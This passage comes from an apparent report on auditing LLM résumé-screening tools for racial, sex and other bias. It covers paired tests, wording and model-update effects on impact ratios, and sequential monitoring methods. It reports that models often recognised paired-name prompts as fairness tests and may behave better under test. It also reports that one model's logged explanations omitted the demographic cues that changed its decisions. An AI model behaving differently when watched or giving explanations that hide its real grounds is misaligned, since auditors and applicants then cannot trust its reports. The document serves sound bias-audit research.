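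Using more names reduces the influence of any one of them. Vohra and Ravikiran removed each of their 40 names in turn and found that no single removal changed a main result by more than 0.02 standard deviations. Using more names doesn't remove associations that a group's names share, but an applicant with such a name receives the same penalty whichever association caused it.

A test also misses bias that depends on cues it doesn't vary. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Besides the name, they varied pronouns, affiliations and descriptions of the applicant. Men's versions might say "decisive" and "technical lead", and women's versions "empathetic" and "people manager". Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary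 recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was higher for men with every model in both roles, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

To find out which cues mattered, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and combined men's names, titles and pronouns with the women's descriptions, and vice versa. Men's descriptions raised the salary in all eight cases tested. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. A test that changed only the names would have missed the effect of the descriptions. But some of the wording could reasonably affect a salary, since a technical lead and a people manager may do different jobs.

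Removing names doesn't necessarily make a résumé neutral. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of medical advice, cites work in which nine models could infer demographic identity from the prose of résumés without names. A paired test might therefore put a woman's name on a résumé that otherwise reads like a man's.

Lists of American names are also of little use for detecting some kinds of discrimination in other countries, such as caste discrimination in India. Roy and colleagues describe mixed evidence there. One study found that models shortlisted names from dominant castes more often, but another changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

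The direction of a bias can depend on whether the auditor asks the model for a hiring decision or a salary. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested several models that are now outdated. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but most of them offered women less pay. GPT-4o-mini showed a similar split in two other studies. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured women by 1.85 points in interview decisions, but Keita and colleagues found that, in the role of an ordinary recruiter, it estimated men's salaries $899 higher on average. An audit that counts only who advances would miss a pay gap, even if it used paired résumés.

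### Fictitious applicants and recognisable tests

Paired tests can use real résumés, which may be less tidy than fictitious ones. Gao and colleagues' invented profiles were short lists of facts, but Gerszberg and colleagues used 120 real, anonymised résumés and changed only the names or pronouns. An employer could do the same with its own past applications, which would also include a realistic share of borderline cases. The result would still apply only to the instructions and model version tested.

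More worryingly, a model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. To investigate this, Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests and asked what the requests were for. When a request contained four applications that differed only in name, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when asked an open question, and every time when choosing from a list. They also ranked all four applicants equally every time. But they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may show only that the models noticed identical content.

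Sending each version separately, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment and *AgentFairBench*, seems to largely avoid the problem. When answering the open question, the models never described a request with a single application as a fairness test. When they could choose that answer from a list, they did so for between 10% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 96% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of these requests. The list probably suggested the answer, since the models also chose it for 74% of requests that involved no demographic comparison. Neither question can establish what a model detected while making its decision.

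### Disparities among real applicants

A paired test removes every difference between the groups except the cue, so it can't measure how a tool affects a real applicant pool. It would find no gap for Tool A in the previous section, which had a ratio of 0.70 but applied the same standard to both sexes. For Tool B, which had a ratio of 1.00 but applied a stricter standard to women, it would find a gap of 14 points among strong résumés and eight among weak ones, provided the tool recognised women by their names.

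For the same reason, a paired test can't detect a job requirement that excludes one group more than another. In a paired test of the diploma requirement from *Griggs*, both copies of a résumé would have the diploma or both would lack it, so the requirement would never produce a discordant pair, however many more Black applicants it excluded. A paired test can provide evidence that a name changed a decision, which is relevant to disparate treatment, but a disparate-impact claim also needs evidence about the people the requirement affects.

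In the census trial, the model originally selected women at 8% of the men's rate. Reversing every decision that depended directly on sex, race or age raised that figure only to 45%, because men and women also differed in education and working hours, which the audit treated as legitimate qualifications.

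## Whether a ratio can catch bias that depends on wording

The wording of a prompt can change which group an LLM favours, and by how much. An impact ratio averages a tool's decisions over every wording it received during the audit period, so a severe disparity under one wording may barely affect the ratio. If a tool halved women's chances for one in ten job advertisements and treated the sexes equally for the rest, the women's ratio would still be about 0.95.

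### Where wording enters the prompt

The employer or vendor writes the instructions, which may give the model a role, list criteria and specify the format of the reply. The job advertisement changes with each position, and some employers add a description of the company and its culture. Résumés also differ in phrasing, language and layout.

A fixed scoring formula doesn't use most of this text. For example, if a formula gives ten points for each year of relevant experience and 20 for a required certificate, the employer could add a page about its culture without changing any score. But an LLM calculates each piece of its reply from the whole prompt, so a paragraph about company culture can change the probability of a "yes", just as a line about the applicant's experience can.

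Résumé wording has a large effect on small models. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presented the same facts about each one in five ways: as bullet points, with extra padding, as paragraphs, in AI-polished prose, and with the jumbled layout that file conversion can produce. Six small LLMs scored each résumé separately, and the researchers checked which of two candidates scored higher. The result changed with the presentation in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, but in only 4% to 5% for two word-matching formulas.

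The design partly explains the contrast, because the rewritten résumés kept many of the key phrases that the formulas score. The formulas also screened poorly, scoring the stronger candidate higher less than half the time. Some of the counted changes were from a tie to a narrow lead, not reversals.

Scores that vary with wording don't change the ratio if the variation affects the groups equally, so a bias audit needs to find the wordings that change the gap between groups.

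### How averaging dilutes a disparity

Let w be the share of applicants whom the tool assesses under a given wording, a the reference group's selection rate under that wording, and b the other group's. If both groups encounter the same mix of wordings, then:

impact ratio = Σ(w × b) / Σ(w × a)

Suppose the tool advances 50% of men under every wording and 50% of women under every wording but one. That wording applies to 10% of applicants, and under it the tool advances 25% of women. The women's overall rate is 0.10 × 25% + 0.90 × 50%, or 47.5%, and the ratio is 0.95.

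When the reference group's rate is the same under every wording and only one wording is harmful, the formula reduces to:

impact ratio = 1 − q(1 − h)

If q is the share of applicants who encounter the harmful wording and h is the impact ratio under that wording, the overall ratio falls below 0.80 only if q is greater than 0.20 / (1 − h).

| Ratio under the harmful wording | Overall ratio if it applies to 10% of applicants | Share of applicants at which the overall ratio reaches 0.80 |
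|---|---|---|
| 0 (rejects the whole group) | 0.90 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 27% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 0.98 | 80% |

These are true ratios, so a larger sample would not lower them.

A harmful wording affects the overall ratio even less if it also makes the tool stricter, because fewer candidates are selected under it. Suppose half the prompts tell the model to accept only exceptional candidates, and it advances 10% of men and 5% of women. Under the other half, it advances 50% of each. The overall rates are then 30% and 27.5%, which gives a ratio of 0.92, but the simplified formula gives 0.75. To correct the formula, q should be the share of the reference group's selections made under the harmful wording, which is one sixth in this example.

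If the groups encounter different mixes of wordings, for instance because women apply more often for certain jobs, the ratio also reflects that difference, as it does when auditors pool jobs. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that hiring rates by sex looked fair in aggregate, but a step-by-step analysis revealed five disparities, including a ratio of 0.786 for shortlisting in mid-salary jobs. The disparities arose from several parts of the process, including the mix of vacancies and the keywords that the agency's analysts chose.

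### How opposite disparities cancel

A tool can also favour men under one wording and women under another, and the disparities can cancel, as they did for the warehouse and finance jobs. Suppose half the men and half the women apply through each of two kinds of advertisement. If the tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women under one kind, and the reverse under the other, each kind has a ratio of 0.70 but the overall ratio is 1.00.

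The overall ratio is exactly 1.00 when the gaps between men's and women's selection rates, weighted by each wording's share, sum to zero (Σ w(b − a) = 0). If one wording produces a gap of g₁ against women and the other a gap of g₂ in their favour, the gaps cancel when the first wording's share is g₂ / (g₁ + g₂).

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found a possible case of such a reversal. They gave six small models 40 invented job advertisements. Half used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and the other half words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". The models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a man or a woman, with no other information about the person.

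For the competitive advertisements, women's average score was 6.72 and men's was 6.85, so women were 0.13 points behind. For the cooperative ones, women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11, which put women 0.42 points ahead. If about 76% of an employer's advertisements used the competitive wording, the overall averages for women and men would be equal.

The drop in women's scores under the competitive wording was statistically significant, and it persisted when the researchers hid the job titles and showed only the descriptions. The reversal is less certain, because the main tests compare each sex's scores between the two wordings rather than women's scores with men's, and a gap of 0.13 points could easily be due to chance.

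A second experiment kept the job titles the same and compared inclusive advertisements with ones that used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". Under the inclusive wording, Black candidates scored 8.45 on average and White candidates 7.16. Under the "cultural fit" wording, the averages were 6.25 and 6.16, so the gap shrank from 1.29 points to 0.09. However, one model, Mistral, scored non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones under this wording.

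Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge that stating a candidate's race or sex outright, with almost no other information, probably exaggerates these effects. The models were recommending jobs to people, which is a different task from screening applicants.

### Anti-bias instructions in realistic prompts

Some earlier studies found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tested whether this still worked in a more realistic prompt. They took real IT résumés, changed the names and pronouns, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a long statement on fair hiring.

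With a simple prompt, the racial gap in interview rates averaged two percentage points or less for all seven models in the table below. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. With Meta's text, the gap rose to about 12 points for Mistral Small and to between seven and nine points for Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. The models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gap was usually smaller.

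The table gives White candidates' impact ratios with Meta's text, calculated from the paper's interview rates.

| Model | Legal reminder | Strong warning | Check for hidden assumptions | Long statement on fair hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.825 | 0.899 | 0.913 | 0.860 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.906 | 0.795 | 0.881 | 0.767 |
| GPT-4o | 0.980 | 0.890 | 0.854 | 0.855 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.673 | 0.882 | 0.708 | 0.754 |
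| Gemma-3 12B | 0.774 | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.816 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.948 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.968 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.958 | 0.979 | 0.994 | 0.966 |

Six of the 28 ratios are below 0.80, whereas the lowest with the simple prompt was 0.94. Changing only the anti-bias instruction moved Mistral's ratio from 0.67 to 0.88. The legal reminder gave the best ratio for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash but the worst for Mistral, so an employer could not safely assume that an instruction that worked with one model would work with another. Each rate comes from roughly 220 to 240 decisions, so chance could explain the smaller differences between columns.

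Meta's text also made most of the models stricter. Mistral recommended 87% of candidates for interview with the simple prompt and 40% with Meta's text. A name usually changes the decision only for borderline candidates, and a stricter model may have more of them, so part of the larger gap may come from strictness rather than what the text said about the company. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference to the gaps, which also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir.

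The effect of an instruction depended on the rest of the prompt. When the researchers asked three commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision, most of the racial gap disappeared. The gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in about the top 10%. When the instruction to check for hidden assumptions was added to that prompt, GPT-4o selected 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of White candidates, a ratio of 0.50.

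The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. None of the model's explanations mentioned either, so an auditor who read only the logged explanations would have missed the bias.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models internally. They identified patterns in a model's internal calculations that correspond to race and sex and shifted them to a neutral midpoint, which brought the average gap below 2.5 points in every setting they tested. To do this, an employer needs access to the model's internals, which commercial providers generally do not give.

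The experiment covered one occupational field and only Black and White candidates, and its prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. Models released since then may respond differently. But the results show that passing a bias test with one prompt does not guarantee passing with another.

### Roles, résumé details and language

In other studies, wording changed the size of a gap but not its direction. Keita and colleagues also varied the instructions in their salary experiment. The models always received the full résumé but were told to base their estimates on the name only, the name and pronouns, or the entire profile. In the ordinary recruiter role, DeepSeek's estimates were 2.3% higher for men when it was told to use the entire profile and 4.5% higher when it was told to use only the name. With the same change in instructions, Llama's gap shrank from 2.2% to 1.3%.

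Giving the model the role of a senior HR expert with fairness training, rather than that of an ordinary recruiter, significantly narrowed the gap between men and women in seven of 15 combinations of model and instruction and widened it in two. Men had the higher average estimate in all 30 combinations of model, role and instruction, so averaging over these wordings would not cancel the gap.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format, the *rirekisho*, and paired each with 12 male and 12 female Japanese names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, received Japanese prompts and scored the candidates from 1 to 10. The experiment took 43,200 requests, including the tests of two remedies.

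Women's names received 0.162 points more on average. An instruction to disregard name and gender reduced the gap to 0.137 points, a change that was not statistically significant. The researchers tested only one such instruction, so another might work better.

They also removed the names, which eliminated nearly the whole gap in the four models they could analyse. This was almost certain to happen, because the name was the only difference between the male and female versions. (GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.)

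An impact ratio would probably miss the Japanese gap. These models' scores had a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 points. If the scores followed a bell curve and half the men passed the cut-off, about 54% of women would pass, giving men an impact ratio of 0.92. If 10% of men passed, the ratio would be about 0.83.

Résumés without names can still lead to unequal results. For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues made 4,000 versions of 100 neutral résumés for Singapore. The versions used languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities to suggest four ethnicities and two sexes. The researchers concluded that these details can materially affect hiring outcomes, and that asking a model for an explanation may amplify the bias.

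### Whether prompts explain the conflicting findings

The studies disagree about whom LLMs favour:

| Study | What the models produced | Main result | Wording tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Interview decision | Favoured Black and female candidates in realistic prompts | Four anti-bias instructions, several company contexts |
| Gao and colleagues | Interview decision | Most later models slightly favoured Black and female names | One standard instruction |
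| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Recommendation score | Direction of the sex gap depended on the advertisement | Two kinds of advertisement in each experiment |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Favoured men | Three instructions, two roles |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Suitability score | Favoured women | With and without a neutrality instruction |

Prompts probably explain part of the disagreement. Karvonen and Marks produced both negligible and large gaps with the same models and résumés, so two teams could reach different conclusions by choosing different prompts. The choice of output to measure also matters, as it did for GPT-4o-mini's interview decisions and salary estimates. Keita and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason their results differ from Karvonen and Marks', but did not test it. The studies also used different models and résumés, so we cannot tell from their results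 how much of the disagreement comes from wording.

The effect of asking a model for reasons is also unsettled. Asking for them reduced the racial gap in one of Karvonen and Marks' settings, but Tan and colleagues warn that it may increase bias. An auditor therefore can't assume a tool that explains its decisions is more or less fair than one that only answers yes or no.

The wording of an audit can create an apparent disparity. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine models on 41,717 paired comparisons and found that forcing a choice between two candidates produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which came from the format and the order of the options, not from a preference for a group. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that general tests of gender bias are also sensitive to wording. Small edits to the prompt cut one older model's bias score from 0.80 to 0.19.

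Vohra and Ravikiran, however, could not reproduce one published wording effect in 40,726 requests. In the original result, a group gained an advantage when models rated applications but suffered a penalty when models ranked them. In their replication, the rating advantage was about half the published size, and any penalty in hiring rankings was smaller than the published one. They also found that the models favoured whichever candidate came first in a list, and this effect was as large as any demographic effect they measured.

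### What an audit would need

An auditor first needs a record of each prompt, including the version of the instructions, the job advertisement, any company text and the résumé as the model received it. The record should also link each prompt to the tool's decision and the applicant's demographic group.

With these records, the auditor can calculate selection rates separately for each type of input. In the earlier example, one type makes up 10% of inputs and cuts the women's rate from 50% to 25%. The overall gap is only 2.5 percentage points, and detecting it with 80% power requires about 6,300 applicants of each sex. Within the harmful type, the gap is 25 points, and detecting it with the same power requires only 55 applicants of each sex, or about 550 of each sex across all inputs.

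Dividing the applicants by type reduces the sample needed to detect the gap. When all applicants are pooled, the gap is multiplied by q, the share who encounter the harmful wording. The sample needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so pooling increases it by a factor of 1/q². Dividing by type increases it by a factor of only 1/q, because an average of 1/q people must apply for one to encounter the harmful wording.

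However, the auditor has to define the types beforehand and keep them broad. Separating every combination of four anti-bias instructions, three company descriptions, two reply formats and two levels of strictness would already give 48 types, most with few applicants.

A paired-résumé test across sampled wordings avoids this shortage. The auditor draws prompts at random from the records, replaces each résumé with matched pairs, and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The chance that m sampled prompts include at least one harmful wording is:

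1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

To have a 95% chance of including the harmful wording at least once, an auditor needs to sample 29 prompts if it appears in 10% of prompts, or 299 if it appears in 1%. The next table compares the methods for the 10% example. The paired calculations assume that 30% of pairs receive different decisions under the harmful wording.

| Method | Sample needed for the stated power |
|---|---|
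| Overall selection rates | 6,300 applicants per group (80%) |
| Rates by type, harmful type known in advance | 550 applicants per group (80%) |
| Rates by type, corrected for testing ten equally common types | 930 applicants per group (80%) |
| Paired test of one known wording | 30 pairs (80%) |
| Paired tests of 29 sampled prompts, corrected for 29 tests | 1,740 pairs, or 60 per prompt (91%) |

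Smaller gaps take more pairs to detect. For a gap of ten points, with 15% of pairs receiving different decisions, the auditor would need about 220 pairs for each of the 29 prompts, or about 12,800 requests. At the price *AgentFairBench* gave for Claude Haiku 4.5, that would cost under $30, although longer prompts would cost more.

Testing more pairs under a single prompt doesn't show how the tool behaves under others. Let s be the typical variation in the gap between wordings, d the share of pairs with different decisions, m the number of wordings and n the number of pairs for each. When the gap is small, the standard error of the average gap is approximately:

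SE = √[ s²/m + d/(m × n) ]

The gaps for Mistral with Meta's text varied by about five percentage points across the four anti-bias instructions. With that variation and d at 15%, testing 1,500 pairs gives a standard error of 5.1 points if all the pairs use one wording, and 1.4 points if they are divided among 30 wordings. An employer that uses exactly one prompt doesn't have this problem, but most employers have more than one job advertisement.

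Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, so the average gap across wordings can still be zero. The auditor should therefore also report how much the gap varies and which wordings produce the largest gaps. The most extreme of 29 results will look bad partly by chance. Retesting that wording on new résumés would show whether the disparity is real.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi propose doing something similar before an employer publishes each advertisement. Software would check the text for loaded vocabulary, the employer's model would score matched candidates from different groups, and any selection-rate ratio below 0.80 would lead to a revision or a human review. Keeping the inputs and outputs would leave a useful record. But the four-fifths threshold would miss the same kinds of bias here as in any other audit.

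### When a plain ratio is enough

A plain ratio can catch the bias if the harmful wording is common. Suppose an employer screened every applicant using Mistral, with Meta's text and the legal reminder in the prompt, and real applicants were selected for interviews at the rates Karvonen and Marks observed, 44% for Black candidates and 30% for White ones. The ratio would be 0.67, and a significance test would need only about 170 applicants of each race for 80% power. If a vendor pooled data from several employers and this employer's applicants made up 10% of the total, the ratio could rise to about 0.97.

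A disparity may also appear across many jobs and résumés scored with the same instructions. Anzenberg and colleagues used one standard prompt throughout, which told the models not to judge candidates on race, yet the lowest racial impact ratio was below 0.80 for eight of the nine LLMs. We can't tell from those ratios whether the prompt contributed to the disparity, since the groups may also have differed in their qualifications. The researchers could test this by scoring the same résumés with different instructions and comparing the ratios.

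## Whether a yearly ratio can catch bias that changes over time

A screening tool's behaviour can change from month to month under the same name. A yearly impact ratio averages over those months, just as it averages over wordings, so it catches a new disparity only if the disparity is large and starts early in the audit period.

### Four kinds of change

Most employers and vendors use an LLM by sending each prompt to a provider, such as OpenAI or Google, with the name of the model they want. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two changes that a provider can make behind that name. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it serves it, for example by adding a safety filter or altering the default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces the model, redirects requests for it to another model or shuts it down.

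The employer or vendor can also edit the prompt, and the mix of applicants can change.

| Change | Example | Who knows when it happened | Would rerunning a fixed set of résumé pairs show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version drift | A new safety filter | The provider | Yes, if it affects those résumés |
| Product drift | A successor replaces a retired model | The provider, and customers who read its notices | Yes, if it affects those résumés |
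| Prompt edit | A new instruction to accept only exceptional candidates | The employer or vendor | Only if the rerun uses the new prompt |
| Different applicants | The employer starts advertising on another site | Often nobody | No |

Any of these changes can move an impact ratio, and the ratio does not show which one did. Tool A in the earlier example applies the same standard to both sexes, so its ratio would be 1.00 if half of the men and half of the women were strong applicants. If wider advertising then lowered the share of strong applicants among women to 30%, the women's ratio would fall to 0.78, although the tool hadn't changed.

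An update can also change the ratio without changing how the model scores men relative to women. If an update lowered everyone's scores and the employer kept its old threshold, the effect would be the same as raising the threshold, which lowered the women's ratio in the earlier bell-curve example.

### What a year's average hides

Suppose a tool advances 50% of every group for ten months. An update then cuts one group's selection rate to 30%, so its ratio is 0.60 for the last two months. If applications arrive evenly, the group's rate for the whole year is (10 × 50% + 2 × 30%) / 12, or 46.7%, and the year's ratio is 0.93.

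The formula for a harmful wording also applies here, with q as the share of the year's applicants who apply after the update. An update that lowers the ratio to 0.60 brings the year's ratio below 0.80 only if it comes in the first half of the year. Even if the tool rejected everyone in the group for the last two months, the year's ratio would still be 0.83.

A significance test would do little better. If 20 members of the group and 200 members of the reference group apply each month, a z-test on the full year's data would detect the gap only about one time in six.

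An audit completed before the update would find a ratio of about 1.00. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection lets an employer rely on a bias audit for a year (*Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144*, 2023). If auditors examined each calendar year separately, the first audit to find the ratio of 0.60 would come at the end of the second year, 14 months after the update. By then the provider might have replaced the model again.

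### The same audit 13 months later

Facchini ran the same bias audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, sending 248,400 requests in total. The audit covered venture investment rather than hiring. Facchini gave each model a short pitch for a start-up and asked whether to invest and, if so, how many euros. The pitch stayed the same within each comparison, while the founder's name and university varied. The names signalled two sexes and six origins, and the universities were either elite, such as Harvard, or less prestigious, such as the University of Utah.

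Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. Facchini sent it identical prompts, and its overall pattern of preferences had changed significantly. The advantage of an elite university shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested. The advantage of French names over White American names, which was 0.30 standard deviations in 2025, disappeared.

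The evidence for each separate change is weaker, because none remained significant after adjusting for differences between individual names and for testing nine effects. A repeat five weeks later gave an elite advantage of 0.38, so ordinary variation between runs probably does not explain the whole shift. But the 2025 responses do not include the name of the model that produced them, so OpenAI could have changed how it served GPT-4.1 or substituted another model.

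GPT-4.1 offered every founder some money in both years, so an impact ratio based on who received funding would have been 1.00 for every group in both audits and detected neither the original bias nor the change.

Facchini also compared each of the four models with its successor. The table shows the average extra amount for founders from elite universities. It also shows the other founders' funding rate divided by the elite founders' rate, a ratio calculated from the paper's figures.

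| Provider | Extra amount, 2025 model | Extra amount, 2026 successor | Funding ratio, 2025 model | Funding ratio, 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €16,950 | €24,987 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every successor model still favoured elite universities, but its overall pattern of preferences differed significantly from its predecessor's. Only DeepSeek's change in the elite advantage remained significant after correction across all the pairs. For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, the two measurements were a year apart, so the comparison can't separate the effect of changing the model from that of anything else that happened in that year.

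DeepSeek's successor showed the preference for elite founders mostly in its decisions about whom to fund. The gap in funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the elite advantage among founders who received money fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at the amounts offered to funded founders would have reported an improvement.

In October 2026, Facchini tested six models on six pitches. The elite advantage was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the advantage varied considerably from pitch to pitch. On the original pitch, the elite advantage for Claude Fable 5.1 had risen from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, although the model's name hadn't changed. Facchini ran each repeat only once, so the rise could reflect an update to the model or unusually large variation between runs.

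An elite degree is not a protected characteristic, and an investor might have good reasons to value one. The study also provides little evidence about whether hiring models keep the same racial or sex bias. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, racial bias reversed direction between GPT-3.5-turbo and most later models.

Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) scored the same altered résumés with 12 models, all now outdated, in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*. Newer versions generally showed less bias, but the share of occupations with a bias related to the applicant's college rose from 20% in Llama 3 to 40% in Llama 3.1. They found no racial or sex bias in either version, so an audit of only race and sex would have missed the increase.

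### How often models change and who is told

Facchini reviewed the public documents and contracts of the five model providers in the study and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models. The companies promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI and Mistral both promised six months but gave three for the models in the study. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on October 8, 2026, and disclosed this in a changelog but not in the model's responses.

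Outsiders can detect some undisclosed changes to a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months. They recorded each model's probabilities for the first word fragment of its reply and looked for sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, an average of 0.86 per service per year. The rate was 2.2 for Fireworks and zero for OpenAI. Most of the changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the average may overstate the rate for the commercial models that an employer is likely to use.

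Only about a quarter of the services on one large marketplace reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the text of the replies. It searches for short prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to start its reply with either of two words. After a tiny change to the model, one of those words usually stops appearing. Of 53 services monitored for 23 days, eight showed a lasting change. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which requests for a Mistral model went to a different model.

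Hourly monitoring costs about $0.14 a year per service with the first method and $0.52 with the second. Neither method can show whether a change affects hiring decisions, let alone whether it harms a particular group.

### How long a ratio of 0.60 takes to show

Suppose an auditor knows the date of an update and runs a single significance test on only the people who applied after it. As before, 20 members of a small intersectional cell and 200 members of the reference group apply each month. The next table shows how long the auditor would have to wait for an 80% chance of a significant result.

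| True selection rates after the update | Impact ratio | Applicants needed from the cell | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 52 | 2.6 |
| 50% and 35% | 0.70 | 94 | 4.7 |
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 213 | 10.7 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.90 | 860 | 43 |

With a correction for 13 cells, the wait to detect a ratio of 0.60 would rise to 4.6 months. A cell with only two applicants a month would need more than two years even without that correction.

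### Why frequent checks raise false alarms

An employer could calculate a rolling ratio each month from the latest three months of data. In the example with an update after month 10, the true rolling ratio would be 0.87 after one month, 0.73 after two and 0.60 after three. It would fall below 0.80 far sooner than the yearly ratio.

Checking more often gives a fair tool more chances to fail. With 20 applicants a month, a fair tool's ratio would fall below 0.80 in about 19% of months, and at least once in about 92% of years. Ratios based on three months of data vary less, but even four separate quarterly checks would raise at least one false alarm in about a quarter of years, and a rolling ratio adds more checks.

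A significance test has the same problem if the auditor repeats the test as data accumulate. At the 5% level, 12 monthly tests on the growing data have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. With weekly tests, the chance is about 32%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value indefinitely is certain to find a significant result eventually, even if there is no disparity.

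### A test that allows any number of checks

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid this problem with a test based on an imaginary gambler who bets that the tool is unfair. In its simplest form, the test works as follows:

1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next two outcomes, one from each group, the gambler uses only past results to choose a stake λ between −0.5 and 0.5. A positive stake is a bet that the reference group does better.
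3. The auditor records each outcome as 1 if the applicant advanced and 0 otherwise.
4. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(reference outcome − other outcome).
5. The auditor flags the tool if the wealth reaches 20, and otherwise returns to the second step.

With a stake of 0.4, the wealth grows by 40% when only the reference applicant advances, shrinks by 40% when only the other applicant does, and stays the same when both advance or neither does.

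If the groups have equal selection rates, the two kinds of mismatch are equally likely, so no stake gives the gambler an expected gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. This limit applies to the whole test, so the auditor can check after every applicant and stop at any time.

After the update in the example, only the reference applicant advances in 35% of pairs, and only the other applicant in 15%. The ideal stake is 0.4, and the wealth's logarithm then grows by an average of:

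0.35 × ln(1.4) + 0.15 × ln(0.6) = 0.041 per pair

The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so with the ideal stake the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 73 pairs, or 3.6 months. But the gambler doesn't know the ideal stake. If the gambler divides the initial wealth evenly among all stakes between −1 and 1, the total would typically reach 20 after about 120 pairs, or six months. Chugg and colleagues instead adjust a single stake after each result.

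These delays are longer than necessary because each pair uses only one reference applicant, although there are ten for every member of the cell. The method also works with averages, and comparing each cell member with the average of ten reference applicants would roughly halve the delays.

The researchers compared their betting-based test with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction, the ordinary tests raised far more false alarms than intended. Tightening the significance threshold for each new batch largely fixed this, but the ordinary tests then usually took longer than the betting-based test to detect bias.

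They also describe a version that ignores gaps smaller than a chosen margin, so that a large tool isn't flagged for a trivial difference. The expected delay grows with the inverse square of the gap beyond that margin. Ignoring gaps of up to five points would therefore make the wait to detect a 20-point gap roughly 1.8 times as long.

### Detecting a change after a long fair period

The six-month figure assumes that betting starts on the day of the update. If the test had already run for ten months while the tool was fair, the gambler would have lost money betting against the tool, and the older data would dilute the new disparity. With the wealth divided evenly among all stakes, detection would then typically take about a year from the update.

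Zhou and colleagues address this by spreading the initial wealth over many possible starting dates, so that some of it is still available when a problem begins. In the example, dividing it equally among the 12 months of the first year would reduce the typical delay from about a year to about nine months. An auditor who knew the date of the update could restart the test then and bring the delay back to six months.

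A method called CUSUM detects changes faster but gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms. In this example, the auditor would keep a running total for the cell, adding 0.34 for each rejected applicant, subtracting 0.51 for each one who advanced, and resetting the total to zero whenever it became negative. The figures reflect how much more or less likely each outcome is at a selection rate of 30% than at 50%.

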